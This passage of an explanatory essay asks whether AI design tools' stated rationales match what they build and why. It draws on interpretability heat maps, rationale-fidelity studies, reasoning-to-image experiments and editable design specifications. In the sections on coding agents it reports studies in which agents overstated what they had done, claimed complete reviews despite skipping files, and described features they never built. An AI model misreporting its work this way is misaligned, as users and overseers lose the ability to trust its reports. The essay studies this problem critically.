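There is also some evidence that training helps models report planted concepts. *Training Introspective Behavior* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model that learned to name concepts that had not appeared in its training, such as "volcano". In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) generate plain-language descriptions of activations without training on examples of correct descriptions. These descriptions might one day help people check a tool's rationale, but their accuracy also needs to be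 checked.

### Heat maps for image generators

A diffusion model that makes posters can't answer questions about itself, but researchers can examine how it used the prompt. Many such models do this through *cross-attention*. At each step of removing noise, every position in the image gives a weight to every word in the prompt, and the weights at each position add up to 1. As *Prompt-to-Prompt Image Editing with Cross Attention Control* (2022) explains, the layer then outputs a weighted average of the information carried by the words:

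output(p) = Σ_w a(p, w) · v(w)

Here p is a position in the image, w is a word, a(p, w) is the weight, and v(w) is a list of numbers representing what the word contributes.

*What the DAAM* (2022) turns these weights into a heat map for each word in the prompt. The weights come from layers that work at different resolutions, so the method enlarges them all to the same size and adds them up:

heat_w(p) = Σ a(p, w), summed over all steps, layers and attention heads

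Suppose the clinic asks for a "calm clinic poster". In the background, "calm" might have a weight of 0.5, "clinic" 0.3 and "poster" 0.2. The heat map for "calm" would be bright there, and someone could take this as proof that the word made the background blue.

A word's weight in an attention map measures how much the model drew on that word, not what difference the word made to the image. If the prompt word "clinic" also pushes the model towards blue, deleting "calm" could raise the weight of "clinic" to 0.6 and leave the background just as blue. The map also divides the weight among words only, so it leaves out the starting noise, which often strongly affects colour. *Attention Dynamics in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes such maps as useful signals of how a prompt is distributed across an image, but not as exact outlines of objects.

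A researcher could test whether the link is causal by generating the poster again with the same prompt and starting noise, but with the weight of "calm" in the background reduced at every step. They should also try reducing the weight of another word by the same amount instead, in case any disturbance changes the colour, and repeat both tests with many seeds. If only the change to "calm" removes the blue, the word helped cause it.

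Researchers have already made similar interventions. Prompt-to-Prompt edits the attention maps during generation so that a user can change the words of the prompt while keeping the image's layout. Park, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Attention Head Position Patterns Can Align with Human Visual Concepts*, scored each attention head for its relevance to particular visual concepts, then tested the scores by weakening the heads in order of relevance. They could also adjust relevant heads to reduce misreadings of words with several meanings and to make the model include objects it would otherwise have left out. These interventions provide stronger evidence than a heat map alone because they show that attention affects the picture.

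Researchers can also draw a map for a word that isn't in the prompt. The map shows which parts of the image the model associates with that word. *BiasMap* (2025) uses such maps to look for hidden social biases in image generators, and they could help the clinic discover an association that nobody asked for. But if the prompt never mentioned "calm", that word cannot have influenced the poster, even if its map is bright.

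Even if "calm" did cause the blue background, part of the rationale would remain untested, because a heat map shows where a word had influence but not why. The map for "calm" could look the same whether the model had learned that blue soothes people or only that captions of blue pictures often contain "calm".

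## Whether design tools build what their rationales describe

A reader can check artefact consistency just by comparing the rationale with the finished design, but finding out why a model made a poster blue requires an experiment on the model.

In *Design Theater*, Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026) checked 120 web interfaces in this way. They use the term "design theater" for confident, professional-sounding rationales that have little to do with what the tool built.

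### Five tools and 24 briefs

The researchers tested ChatGPT, Claude, Firebase Studio, Vercel v0 and Bolt with their default settings. Each tool received the same 24 briefs, eight of each kind:

- *Structural* briefs were mainly about organising information, for example on a local business's website.
- *Styling* briefs were mainly about colour, typography and spacing, sometimes for users with limited literacy or under emotional stress.
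- *Functional* briefs were mainly about behaviour, for example a reservation page where people pick a date and time, enter their details and confirm.

All the briefs told the tools to write plain HTML, CSS and JavaScript without any libraries.

The researchers collected everything each tool told the user about its design, including text it wrote before or alongside the code. They then extracted every claim specific enough to check, such as "I will use a three-column grid", and left out vague ones such as "I will make the design user-friendly".

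Two evaluators independently compared each claim with the interface. They gave a claim 1 point if the tool had fully implemented it, half a point if it had partly implemented it, and 0 otherwise. If the tool had built something different, the claim got 0 even if the alternative suited the brief just as well. The evaluators discussed their disagreements, and a third person settled the rest. Before discussion, their agreement was 0.70 on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect, and it ranged from 0.53 to 0.85 for individual tools. Nearly all the disagreements were about whether to classify a claim as "partial" or put it in an adjacent class.

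The *Thinking Fidelity Score* (TFS) is the average number of points per claim:

TFS = (1.0 · N_full + 0.5 · N_partial) / N_total

| Tool | Model | All briefs | Structural | Styling | Functional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| Bolt | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| ChatGPT | GPT-5 Thinking | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| Vercel v0 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
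| Firebase Studio | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.55 | 0.43 |
| Mean | | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Functional briefs had the lowest average score, but not every tool scored lowest on them. Claude did slightly better on them than on structural briefs, while Vercel v0 dropped from 0.83 to 0.56. The 0.56 is very uncertain (95% confidence interval 0.36 to 0.77) because it comes from only eight pages. Each tool made one page per brief, so some of the differences between tools may be due to chance. The developers of all these models have since released newer ones, so the scores may not describe the tools people use now.

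### What a score of 0.75 means

According to the paper's abstract, "roughly 25%" of the rationales are not implemented. That would follow from a score of 0.75 only if the evaluators had never given half credit. Suppose a rationale contains ten claims, of which the tool fully implements six, partly implements three and omits one. The score is (6 + 1.5)/10 = 0.75, but only one claim in ten is missing from the page.

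More generally, if p is the share of claims that a tool partly implements, a score of 0.75 means that

share missing = 0.25 − p/2

share missing or partial = 0.25 + p/2

The missing share can't be negative, so p can't be more than 0.5. This means that between 0% and 25% of the claims are missing, and between 25% and 50% are missing or only partly fulfilled. Elsewhere in the paper, Imteyaz and colleagues write that about one in four rationales "did not fully appear", which is the lowest figure the score allows. For functional briefs, up to 34% of the claims could be missing, and between 34% and 68% are missing or only partly fulfilled. The exact shares can't be calculated because the paper doesn't give the number of claims in each class.

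These are averages over interfaces, so a rationale with three claims counts as much as one with thirty. The score also doesn't count omissions, so a tool that wrote only "I used a white background" would get a perfect score for any page with a white background.

### A tool can do what it says and still miss the brief

Imteyaz and colleagues used a second measure, the *Principle Adherence Score* (PAS), to check whether the pages met needs that the brief implied. They chose two established design principles for each brief in advance, then wrote the brief so that it called for both without naming them. A brief that mentioned nervous first-time users, for instance, might call for an easy way to undo mistakes. The evaluators gave each principle 1 or 0, with no half credit:

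PAS = (P₁ + P₂)/2

The mean score was 0.54. ChatGPT did best, implementing 35 of the 48 principles, and Firebase Studio did worst, with 14. The tools did much worse on functional briefs than on the others. Four of the five scored 0.06 or below on them, implementing at most one of 16 principles each, while ChatGPT implemented six. The missing features included ways to see what the system was doing, undo an action and recover from errors.

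Claude's functional pages scored 0.85 for matching their rationales but only 0.06 for meeting the implied needs. Most likely, the rationales rarely mentioned the missing features. The clinic's tool could similarly describe and build a calendar, a blue header and a confirmation button, but give patients no way to change an appointment after choosing the wrong date. The rationale would be true, so the manager might not notice the problem until patients began to phone.

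The ban on libraries may have lowered some of these scores, because ready-made components often handle errors and keyboard use automatically. Imteyaz and colleagues accept this for PAS but argue that it can't explain the TFS results, since the tools chose their own claims. I don't think that follows, because a tool that usually builds pages from such components might still describe their features, then fail to reproduce them without a library.

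### Checking a claim about contrast

A reviewer has to use a page to find out whether its error messages work, but can check some visual claims with arithmetic. Suppose the clinic's tool writes that its page has "accessible contrast" and sets the appointment times in grey (#999999) on white.

The usual standard is the Web Content Accessibility Guidelines (WCAG), published by the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C). W3C's *Technique G18* gives the formula for contrast:

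contrast ratio = (L₁ + 0.05) / (L₂ + 0.05)

L₁ is the relative luminance of the lighter colour and L₂ that of the darker one, on a scale from 0 for black to 1 for white. Luminance is a weighted sum of red, green and blue:

L = 0.2126 R + 0.7152 G + 0.0722 B

R, G and B are each calculated from c, the corresponding colour value divided by 255. If c is 0.04045 or less, the result is c/12.92. Otherwise, it is ((c + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4.

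For the clinic's grey text, the calculation goes as follows:

1. The hexadecimal number 99 is 153 in ordinary notation, and 153/255 = 0.6.
2. This is above 0.04045, so R, G and B are each ((0.6 + 0.055)/1.055)^2.4 ≈ 0.3185.
3. The three weights add up to 1, so the grey's luminance is also about 0.3185. White has a luminance of 1.
4. The contrast ratio is (1 + 0.05)/(0.3185 + 0.05) ≈ 2.85, or 2.85:1.

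The minimum contrast ratio is 4.5:1 for normal text and 3:1 for large text, so the grey fails at any size. The lightest neutral grey that passes for normal text on white is #767676, at 4.54:1. The next lighter grey, #777777, fails at 4.48:1 because W3C's *Understanding SC 1.4.3 Contrast (Minimum) (Level AA)* forbids rounding up. According to the same document, earlier standards recommended 3:1 for people with normal vision, and W3C multiplied this by 1.5 to compensate for the contrast sensitivity lost with 20/40 vision, which is typical at about age 80. The difference between 2.85:1 and 4.5:1 therefore matters in practice for a clinic with elderly patients.

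The calculation shows that the claim is false, but not how the tool chose the grey. The tool may have ignored contrast, or it may have tried to pick a readable grey and misjudged it. In the second case, "I chose this grey for accessible contrast" would give the real reason, even though the contrast is too low.

Newer models make this kind of mistake too. For *Can Vibe Coding Produce Accessible Websites*, Huq, Haider and colleagues (2026) had coding agents build 90 websites with four models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5. Automated checkers found text with too little contrast on all 90 sites, in an average of about 63 elements per site. Yet 80 of the sites passed every test of whether they did what the brief asked.

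Huq and colleagues compared the sites with WCAG rather than with the agents' own claims, but they could also read the agents' reasoning for 81 sites. For 39 of these, the agents mentioned accessibility, mostly in connection with labels, page structure and keyboard use. Sites whose agents mentioned it more often did not score significantly better, though the result was borderline. None of the agents ran an accessibility check. When the researchers supplied scripts for measuring contrast in 24 further runs, the share of elements with too little contrast fell from 12.5% to 4.0%, though these sites still had accessibility faults. A claim about contrast is therefore more believable if the log shows that the tool measured it.

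### What a mismatch shows about the process

Imteyaz and colleagues state that TFS measures the size of the gap between rationale and interface, "not its cause". It can't identify the cause partly because they pooled text from different stages of the work.

Suppose the clinic's tool first writes "I will add tabs that patients can operate from the keyboard", then builds tabs that respond only to a mouse. The sentence may accurately describe a plan that the tool failed to carry out. If the tool instead writes "I added tabs that patients can operate from the keyboard" after finishing the page, it misdescribes what it built. Both cases lower TFS by the same amount, although the first is a failure of building and the second a failure of reporting.

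*STBridge* (2026) separates similar failures in models that both interpret and generate images. The researchers gave a model a picture and an editing instruction, then asked for both the edited picture and a description of it. In a "generation miss", the description is right but the picture lacks the change. In an "understanding miss", the picture has the change but the description omits it. The instruction helps show which output is wrong, but the brief for a poster or web page often can't, because it leaves most of the choices open.

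If a tool misdescribes a feature of its design, the reason it gives for that feature doesn't explain the design, whichever step failed. For example, if the buttons are small, "I made the buttons large for patients with unsteady hands" doesn't explain their size.

An accurate description of a design doesn't show why the tool made it that way either. A tool could get a perfect TFS on every page while its rationales misstated the reason for every choice. Detecting this would require a test such as editing the brief and running the tool again.

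Imteyaz and colleagues also suspect that tools present stock designs as tailored to the brief. To study this, they compared screenshots of the pages that different tools made from the same brief. Their *Design Homogeneity Index* has three parts, which measure how far apart two designs are in overall appearance, layout, and colour, so lower numbers mean greater similarity. Average distances between pairs of tools ranged from 0.119 to 0.151 for overall appearance, 0.181 to 0.211 for layout, and 20.6 to 39.7 for colour.

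The researchers conclude that the tools converge in appearance and layout but vary more in colour. However, the narrow ranges for appearance and layout show only that all the pairs were about equally far apart, whether that distance was small or large. The study has no pages by human designers for comparison.

The index also can't show whether a tool adapts to its brief, because it never compares one tool's pages for different briefs. Five tools might all give a clinic a plain, calm page because the brief calls for one, then give a nightclub something completely different.

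### What coding agents report about their work

Many tools that build web pages are coding agents, and researchers have checked coding agents' reports on a larger scale than design rationales. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, compared 435 reports from real programming sessions with the session records. They found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of the reports (37%). One agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", which loads more entries as the reader moves down the page, but the code used a "Load more" button.

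Yang and colleagues separately examined the kinds of errors in 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong or unsupported after users challenged them. About 69% overstated what the agent had achieved, often alongside real progress. One agent that had to add dropdown menus to a page updated one form and reported that all the changes were in place, but other controls on the page were still plain text boxes. Another claimed to have added a tooltip in seven places, but in one of them it had imported the tooltip's code without displaying it. The evaluators in the design study would probably have given claims like these half credit.

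Yang and colleagues call such reports "unfaithful", meaning that they don't match the record of the work. Comparing a report with that record checks more than artefact consistency, because the record includes commands and test results, but it doesn't show why an agent chose one design over another.

A record is still essential for checking claims about work that leaves no trace in the artefact, such as "I checked every page for contrast". In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested 12 models on claims of this kind. They asked agents to review collections of files and report how they had scoped the review, then checked the logs to see which files the agents had opened. Although reading a single distinctive line counted as covering a file, the agents missed at least one file in 68% of the runs. In 80% of those runs, the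 final response was misleading because it claimed that the review was complete or didn't disclose the gap. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file.

Other studies give a much more favourable picture. In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues (2026) found a serious mismatch between description and code in only 1.7% of 23,247 pull requests, which are proposed code changes with a written description. But they measured mismatch with an automatic score based on general signs, such as whether the description was long enough for the size of the change and whether the agent had edited the types of file it mentioned. This score would not detect that "infinite scroll" was really a button. In a sample that the researchers also checked by hand,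 it missed about 45% of the clear mismatches. Among the 432 partly or wholly mismatched descriptions they classified, the most common problem, at 45%, was a claimed change that the agent had not made.

Two further studies measured text similarity. *How AI Coding Agents Modify Code* (2026) found that agents' descriptions resembled their code changes about as closely as people's did, with agents scoring 0.94 and people 0.93 on one measure. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared descriptions with the shorter messages attached to individual edits and found a slightly closer match for people, at 0.88, than for agents, at 0.86. These results suggest that agents usually describe the right subject. They are weak evidence that each claim is true, since a description can be nearly identical to an accurate one and still contain a false claim.

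In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 programming sessions from ordinary use and found 16,118 episodes in which a developer corrected or objected to something an agent had done. About 23% involved an inaccurate report of the agent's own work. Corrections and objections became less common during the period studied, but a growing share involved inaccurate reports. The count includes only errors that developers noticed and mentioned, and the clinic's manager, who can't read code, would probably notice fewer.

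Another model could do some of the checking. Yang and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra each report along with the record of the work. When they asked it only to find unfaithful claims, it caught 60% of those human annotators had identified. This rose to 87%, with fewer false alarms, when it checked each claim against the kinds of error the researchers had catalogued. A similar check on a design rationale would need the finished page as well as the code, since some faults appear only when someone uses the page.

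Admissions of incomplete work may be more reliable than claims of success. *AgentSWE* (2026) tests how well coding agents can build other agents, and compares the builders' final reports with the records of their work. The records did not support nine of the reports, all of which claimed completion, but they contradicted none of the 21 reports that admitted partial completion or failure. If design tools behave the same way, the clinic's manager could generally believe a tool that writes "the calendar doesn't work on phones yet", but should try booking an appointment before believing a claim that the calendar is finished.

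## Whether reasoning written before a design controls it

If a tool writes its reasoning before it builds a page, the reasoning could influence the page. Some of the clearest experiments on this question use models that reason in text and then draw a picture.

### Drawing a picture from written reasoning

*UReason* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight open *unified multimodal models*, which process and generate both text and images. Its 2,000 requests describe the desired picture only indirectly. In one, a street vendor is about to put sour cream on a beef taco when the customer shouts "No dairy!", and the model has to draw the finished taco. For other requests, the model has to work out how many objects are left after a series of events, what arrangement follows from several rules, which word to include, or what a piece of code would display.

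Every request has a criterion that a picture either meets or fails, such as an exact number of apples. Another model judged the pictures and agreed with human judges about 92% to 93% of the time.

Write P for the request and I for the image. When a model reasons first, it writes some intermediate thoughts, T, and ends with a *refined prompt*, F, which is its own description of the picture it should draw. The researchers compared three settings:

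1. The model draws from the request alone: P → I.
2. The model reasons and then draws with everything still in its context: P, T, F → I.
3. The model reasons in the same way, but the researchers delete the request and the thoughts before it draws: F → I.

The second and third settings use the same refined prompt, so a model that drew what it had planned should do about equally well in both.

On a subset of 500 requests, the model Bagel drew a correct picture 6.6% of the time from the request alone, 17.8% with its full reasoning, and 62.6% with only the refined prompt. Across all eight models, reasoning before drawing raised accuracy by 0.4 to 19.2 percentage points, and deleting everything except the refined prompt raised it by a further 7.6 to 44.8 points.

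Bagel scored low in the second setting even though its reasoning was usually correct. A model judge found the reasoning correct for 93.4% of the requests, but only 17.8% of the pictures were correct, so for at least 75.6% of the requests Bagel reasoned correctly and drew the wrong thing. For the taco, it concluded that there should be no sour cream, then drew a taco with sour cream.

### Why the extra text did so much damage

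A longer text might be harder for the model to use. To test this, the researchers repeated the refined prompt four times, which made it about as long as a typical full piece of reasoning, and eight times. They also kept the refined prompt fixed and put different thoughts in front of it, either Bagel's own or ones Bagel had written for an unrelated request. The table gives Bagel's results.

| Text that Bagel drew from | Correct pictures |
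|---|---|
| Request alone | 6.6% |
| Request, thoughts and refined prompt | 17.8% |
| Unrelated thoughts and refined prompt | 16.4% |
| Its own thoughts and refined prompt | 21.0% |
| Refined prompt, eight times over | 56.6% |
| Refined prompt, four times over | 60.4% |
| Refined prompt alone | 62.6% |
| Refined prompt written from the correct answer | 69.6% |

Length explains little of the drop in score. Repeating the refined prompt four times lowered the score by 2.2 points, whereas putting Bagel's own reasoning before the prompt lowered it by 41.6. Changing the layout of the text also made little difference.

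Bagel did only 4.6 points better with its own reasoning than with reasoning about an unrelated picture. The text before the refined prompt clearly affected what Bagel drew, but the model seems to have made little use of the reasoning in it.

Yang and colleagues suggest that words in the reasoning can bring objects into the picture even when the reasoning rules them out. In the taco picture, the word "cream" in Bagel's thoughts had strong attention weights in the area where the cream appeared. Across the requests they analysed, a token in the thoughts received, on average, more than half as much attention as a token in the refined prompt. Attention weights alone don't prove this, but the experiment with swapped thoughts shows that the surrounding text has a causal effect. If design tools have the same weakness, writing "avoid red, because it may alarm anxious patients" in a plan could make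 a red header more likely.

For the last row of the table, Gemini 3.1 Pro was given the correct answer and wrote an ideal refined prompt, which a person then checked. Bagel still got 30.4% of the pictures wrong, so some of its failures come from drawing. With full reasoning, Bagel scored 82.2 points below perfect. About 30 of those points can therefore be attributed to failures to draw even what a correct prompt describes, 7 to faults in Bagel's own refined prompts, and 45 to the text around those prompts.

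The researchers also sorted Bagel's failures in the second setting by type. In 75.4% of them, the reasoning was right but the picture had the wrong count, position, attribute or lettering. In 10.6%, Bagel misunderstood what kind of picture to make, for example by drawing the code itself. In 8.2%, it added things nobody had asked for, and in 5.8% it reasoned incorrectly.

Reasoning influences the picture but doesn't reliably determine it. It probably helped Bagel a lot, since Bagel wrote the refined prompt after working out what the request implied. But a reader who saw only the correct reasoning and expected the picture to match it would usually have been wrong.

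### What this means for design rationales

A developer could copy the third setting by passing only the final description to the step that makes the artefact. This should improve the results, and it also makes the process easier to follow, because the earlier reasoning can then affect the artefact only through that description. If the clinic's tool reasons about anxious patients but passes on only "a booking page with a blue header", their anxiety can affect the page only if it led the tool to write "blue".

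UReason tests only whether a picture matches the conclusion of the reasoning. Even a score of 100% would not show whether the reason given for a choice, such as "because it is calming", had any effect.

The requests also differ from most design briefs because a judge can check whether a picture meets them. A judge can see whether a taco has sour cream, but can't check in the same way whether a poster feels calm. A model might follow a loose aim such as "calm" more easily than an exact count, since many pictures would satisfy it, but it might also ignore the aim without anyone noticing.

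The study leaves out closed commercial systems such as Google's Nano Banana Pro. These systems don't show their full reasoning, and outsiders can't tell whether one model does all the work, so the researchers couldn't delete the thoughts while keeping the refined prompt. The best commercial systems may follow their reasoning much more closely than Bagel does.

### Building from another model's plan

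Researchers can also test whether a plan matters by replacing it with a better one. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs*, using *Besiege*, a game in which players build machines from standard parts. A model writes out its design reasoning, then writes a program that adds parts one at a time and specifies which face of an earlier part each one attaches to. The game simulates the machine, and in the catapult task the score depends on how far the machine throws a boulder.

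Some models described a sensible mechanism and then wrote a program that didn't build it. To separate planning from building, the researchers gave several models the design reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest planner they tested, in place of their own. The models' machines then looked more like catapults and often performed better, so the reasoning did influence the designs. But the models still attached parts in the wrong places or turned them the wrong way. The evidence for the closer resemblance is a set of pictures, so it's hard to say how large that improvement was.

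Small errors of this kind can stop a catapult from working. In one of Gemini's designs, the plan was sound but the container for the boulder was in the wrong position, so the catapult threw nothing. It worked after a person made a small change.

The models may have tried to follow the plan but failed because they couldn't work out where the parts would end up. When Zhang and colleagues showed them faulty programs and asked which parts overlapped, Gemini 2.5 Pro found 41.6% of the overlapping pairs, and the seven other models found between 2.6% and 20.8%.

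More detailed plans helped some models and hurt others. In one comparison, a planning agent either described what each section of the catapult should do or gave step-by-step building instructions. With the step-by-step instructions, Gemini built seven valid machines in eight attempts, up from five, but Kimi K2 built none, down from six. Building agents also tended to follow flawed plans too closely, and kept improving the wrong mechanism instead of replacing it.

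The developers of these models have since released newer ones, and writing a web page is easier in one respect because the browser calculates most of the positions. Still, the clinic's tool could write a plan to "put the booking button where patients will see it first" and then write code that puts it below a large photograph.

### Specifications that a user can edit

Some design tools turn the plan into a list of separate decisions that people can change before the tool builds anything. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Human-AI Synergy in UI Design*, call these "editable checkpoints". Their system, PrototypeFlow, makes app screens with separate modules for text, images and icons. It regenerates the whole screen if a designer changes the colour theme, but if the designer changes only the description of one image, it reruns just the image module and leaves the text and icons as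 they were.

*LegoUI* (Zhou, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to web pages and keeps a more detailed record. The system first breaks the brief into short items, each stating one decision about the page's purpose, components, layout, behaviour or style. It then adds items of its own in stages. In the paper's example, a student asks for a blog page, and the system proposes that "the logo should use strong contrast to reinforce brand recognition". It labels every item as coming from the brief, the model or the user.

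The user can accept or reject each item and add new ones. LegoUI keeps a rejected item in the record but marks it as removed, and passes that mark to the model that writes later items. A language model then writes the page's code from the current list. If the student rejects the sentence about the logo, the model writing the code may still give the logo strong contrast. The paper also doesn't describe any way to keep the rest of the page unchanged when the model rewrites the code.

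Zhou and colleagues evaluated the first step on 40 briefs by comparing the items that LegoUI extracted with checklists that people had agreed on, which contained 484 items in total. Accuracy ranged from 89.3% for style to 100% for relations between components, and the system added nothing that the briefs didn't state. This shows that LegoUI can list what a brief asks for. The evaluation didn't cover the items that the model infers or whether the finished page follows the list.

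In a user study, 15 people rated pages from five tools without knowing which tool had made each page. LegoUI's pages scored 4.22 out of 5 for matching the brief, compared with 3.82 for the next best tool, Claude. Each tool made only one page for each of three briefs, so luck could explain part of the gap. The participants also felt they had more control with LegoUI than with two other tools, but the study didn't measure how often an edit had the intended effect.

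When one participant found that several "Continue reading" links led to the same placeholder page, they edited the specification to say that each link should lead to its own page. Other participants found it hard to predict what an item in the specification would do, especially when it affected several components. LegoUI also doesn't yet detect when a late edit contradicts an earlier decision.

### A graph with reasons in it

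LegoUI's items are mostly decisions, and only some include a reason. *ToMigo* (Hegemann, Wen and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool for posters, book covers and similar designs that stores reasons separately from decisions. It builds a graph from a brief and some reference images. Each node is a decision, such as a cartoon style, a playful mood or a blue background, and the links between nodes carry written reasons. For a book cover about magic tricks, the reason on a link could be that bright blue is typical of cartoons and so strengthens the cartoon style.

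These links show how the decisions fit together, not how the model made them. The researchers found that people described such relationships in both directions, since a mood can suggest a colour and a colour can support a mood. To keep the graph simple, the researchers made every link run from the detail to the larger aim. A link from blue to the cartoon style therefore means that blue suits the style, which would be true even if the model had picked blue first and thought of the cartoon style afterwards.

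Users can rewrite, add, delete or lock nodes, and they can click on an icon to read the reasons. An edit can reach the picture in three ways:

- "Generate new" turns the visual nodes into a prompt and makes a new picture from it and the reference images.
- "Update" compares the current picture with every node, lists the differences and has an image model edit the picture to remove them.
- "Apply to design" has the image model carry out or emphasise a single node.

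According to this description, the prompt for a new picture comes from the nodes, not from the reasons on the links. A reason can still affect the picture indirectly, because ToMigo checks the graph for consistency after new input and may change related nodes. For example, if someone changes the art style from cartoon to photograph, the system may also change the colours. But if the nodes stay the same, the reasons on the links have no obvious way to affect the picture.

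Hegemann and colleagues first tested how well the system interpreted what people wanted. Participants rated the match between the graph and their idea at 4.22 out of 5 on average, across 280 design ideas. They rated pictures made from the graph at 3.98 and pictures made without it at 4.02, which the researchers called equivalent. The graph therefore gave people something accurate to read and edit, but it didn't improve the first picture.

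In a second study, 31 participants could edit their designs for up to 15 minutes. ToMigo users agreed more strongly than users of an ordinary chat interface that the system helped them work out how to get the best design (an average of 3.88 versus 3.07). The other differences were not statistically significant. In interviews, ToMigo users described changing "vivid" to "desaturated" when a picture was too bright, or locking the colours while they worked on other details. One person in the chat group complained that the system's comments about its changes often didn't match the picture. As with LegoUI, the researchers reported people's impressions of control but not how often each edit worked.

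### Where the specification came from

An editable specification shows what the model decided but not why. Suppose the clinic's tool lists "blue header, to calm anxious patients" and labels it as the model's own suggestion. The manager can tell from the label that nobody at the clinic asked for blue, but the tool may have chosen blue by default rather than to calm patients.

ToMigo instructs its model to cite the part of the brief or the reference image that supports each feature, which makes it harder for the model to invent things the user never mentioned. But a model can choose a feature first and look for supporting evidence afterwards, so the citation doesn't show that the evidence led to the choice. If the model learned to plan from reasons that another model reconstructed from finished designs, it may be especially good at writing convincing justifications of this kind.

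The manager can still use the specification without knowing where it came from. If changing "blue" to "green" in it reliably gives a green header, the manager can get the page the clinic needs. Knowing where the specification came from matters more to someone who wants to predict what the tool will do for the next clinic when nobody edits the specification.

### Editing one reason and regenerating

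Anyone with access to a tool's plan can test whether a stated reason controls the design. The idea is to change one reason, build the page again, and check whether the intended property changes while everything else stays the same. For the clinic, the plan might say "the page should feel calm" and then "the header is blue". The test could run as follows:

1. Before starting, write down what the edit should change and what it shouldn't. If "calm" becomes "energetic", a warmer header would be a reasonable change, but the calendar and the opening hours should stay the same.
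2. Build 100 pages from the original plan and another 100 from the same plan, to find out how much the pages vary when nobody edits anything.
3. Change "calm" to "energetic" and build 100 more.
4. As a control, change "calm" to "soothing", which means nearly the same thing, and build another 100. If this changes the header too, the tool is probably reacting to any new wording.
5. Have someone who doesn't know which plan produced which page record the header colour and the other properties.

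Two numbers summarise the result:

control = p(after) − p(before)

spillover = d(edited) − d(unedited)

p is the share of pages with the intended property, here a warm header. d(edited) is the average share of the other properties that differ when each page from the original plan is paired with one from the edited plan. d(unedited) is the same average for pairs made from the two batches from the original plan. A reason that precisely controls the design would have a control score near 1 and a spillover near 0.

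A tester who changes only the word "calm" may get a misleading result, because the plan still says "blue" and the code may simply follow that word. The tester should therefore also try plans that leave the colour open. These invented results show why:

| Reason in the plan | Colour in the plan | Warm headers out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Calm | Blue | 2 |
| Energetic | Blue | 3 |
| Calm | Left open | 8 |
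| Soothing | Left open | 9 |
| Energetic | Left open | 71 |

When the plan includes "blue", changing the reason has almost no effect, and the control score is 0.03 − 0.02 = 0.01. When the plan leaves the colour open, the score is 0.71 − 0.08 = 0.63. The reason can therefore guide the choice of colour, but only when the plan doesn't already name one. If 14% of the other properties differ between unedited pages and 17% differ after the edit, the spillover is 0.03.

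These results still don't show how "blue" got into the original plan. To investigate, the tester can keep the plan up to the sentence about calm, change that sentence, and let the tool rewrite the rest. If the tool now writes "orange" instead of "blue", the sentence about calm influences the colour in the plan. If it writes "blue" again, the colour probably came from something else, such as the logo or a default. This test works only when the plan gives the reason before the decision.

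Some side effects are desirable. A designer who changes the mood of a page may want the buttons to change along with the header, and ToMigo is built to revise related decisions to keep a design coherent. The tester should list such changes in advance and not count them as spillover. Otherwise a tool that changes only the header would score better than one that keeps the whole page consistent.

Among the experiments above, the one with swapped thoughts in UReason comes closest to this test, but it replaced all of the reasoning at once. LegoUI and ToMigo store their decisions in a form that would make it fairly easy to change single reasons and count the results, but their evaluations didn't do this. A tool could pass the test and still give a false explanation of its design. For example, it might have put "calm" in the plan only because medical pages usually mention it, and then followed the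 word when it chose the colour.

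## The case for rationales that do not describe the process

An AI tool's rationale often doesn't reflect how the tool made a design, but some readers don't need to know how it was made. Several researchers have argued that a text about a design can be useful without recording the process, and one of the best arguments dates from 1986.

### Text as part of the work

In 1973, the artist Michael Craig-Martin put a glass of water on a shelf beside a text in which he insisted that the glass was an oak tree. The text is written as an interview. When asked whether it was difficult to change the water into a tree, he replies, "No effort at all," though it took him years to realise he could do it. The National Gallery of Australia bought the work in 1977.

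In *On the Notion of Framing in Computational Creativity*, Charnley, Pease and Colton (2012) argue that the glass has no creative value without its title and text. They study software that makes art and call the text around a work its *framing*. After analysing thirteen interviews with artists, they propose that software should answer questions about its motivation, intention and process.

They write that the answers "need not be factually accurate", because human artists also forget, falsify or blur the story of their work. They suggest pairing the program that makes the artefact with a second program that generates stories about it. These stories could mix fact with fiction and even give the software a simulated religious belief.

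Charnley and colleagues also point out that software, unlike artists, can keep an exact audit trail. A program that evolves pictures over many generations could show every ancestor of the finished one. The trail has gaps if the program used a source that has since changed, such as a news feed. They treat this record as possible material for the story, and warn that too much detail can be dull.

The argument works well in a gallery, where visitors know that an artist may be playing with them. The clinic's manager has no such warning, so "I chose a blue header because it calms anxious patients" looks like an ordinary statement about work the clinic ordered, and the manager may rely on it.

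*Explainable Computational Creativity* (Llano, d'Inverno and colleagues, 2022), a later paper that Pease and Colton co-wrote, puts more weight on the real process. It calls for creative software to expose the steps, assessments and influences behind its ideas. In an imagined example, a system and an advertising executive are designing a toothpaste advert. The system suggests a picture of someone gambling with teeth, because teeth and dice are both white, shiny and cube-shaped. The executive thinks the link to toothpaste is too remote. When the system displays its network of concepts, the executive notices that dice and teeth aren't directly connected and suggests blending them into one image. An invented story about the system's inspiration would have revealed the missing connection only by luck.

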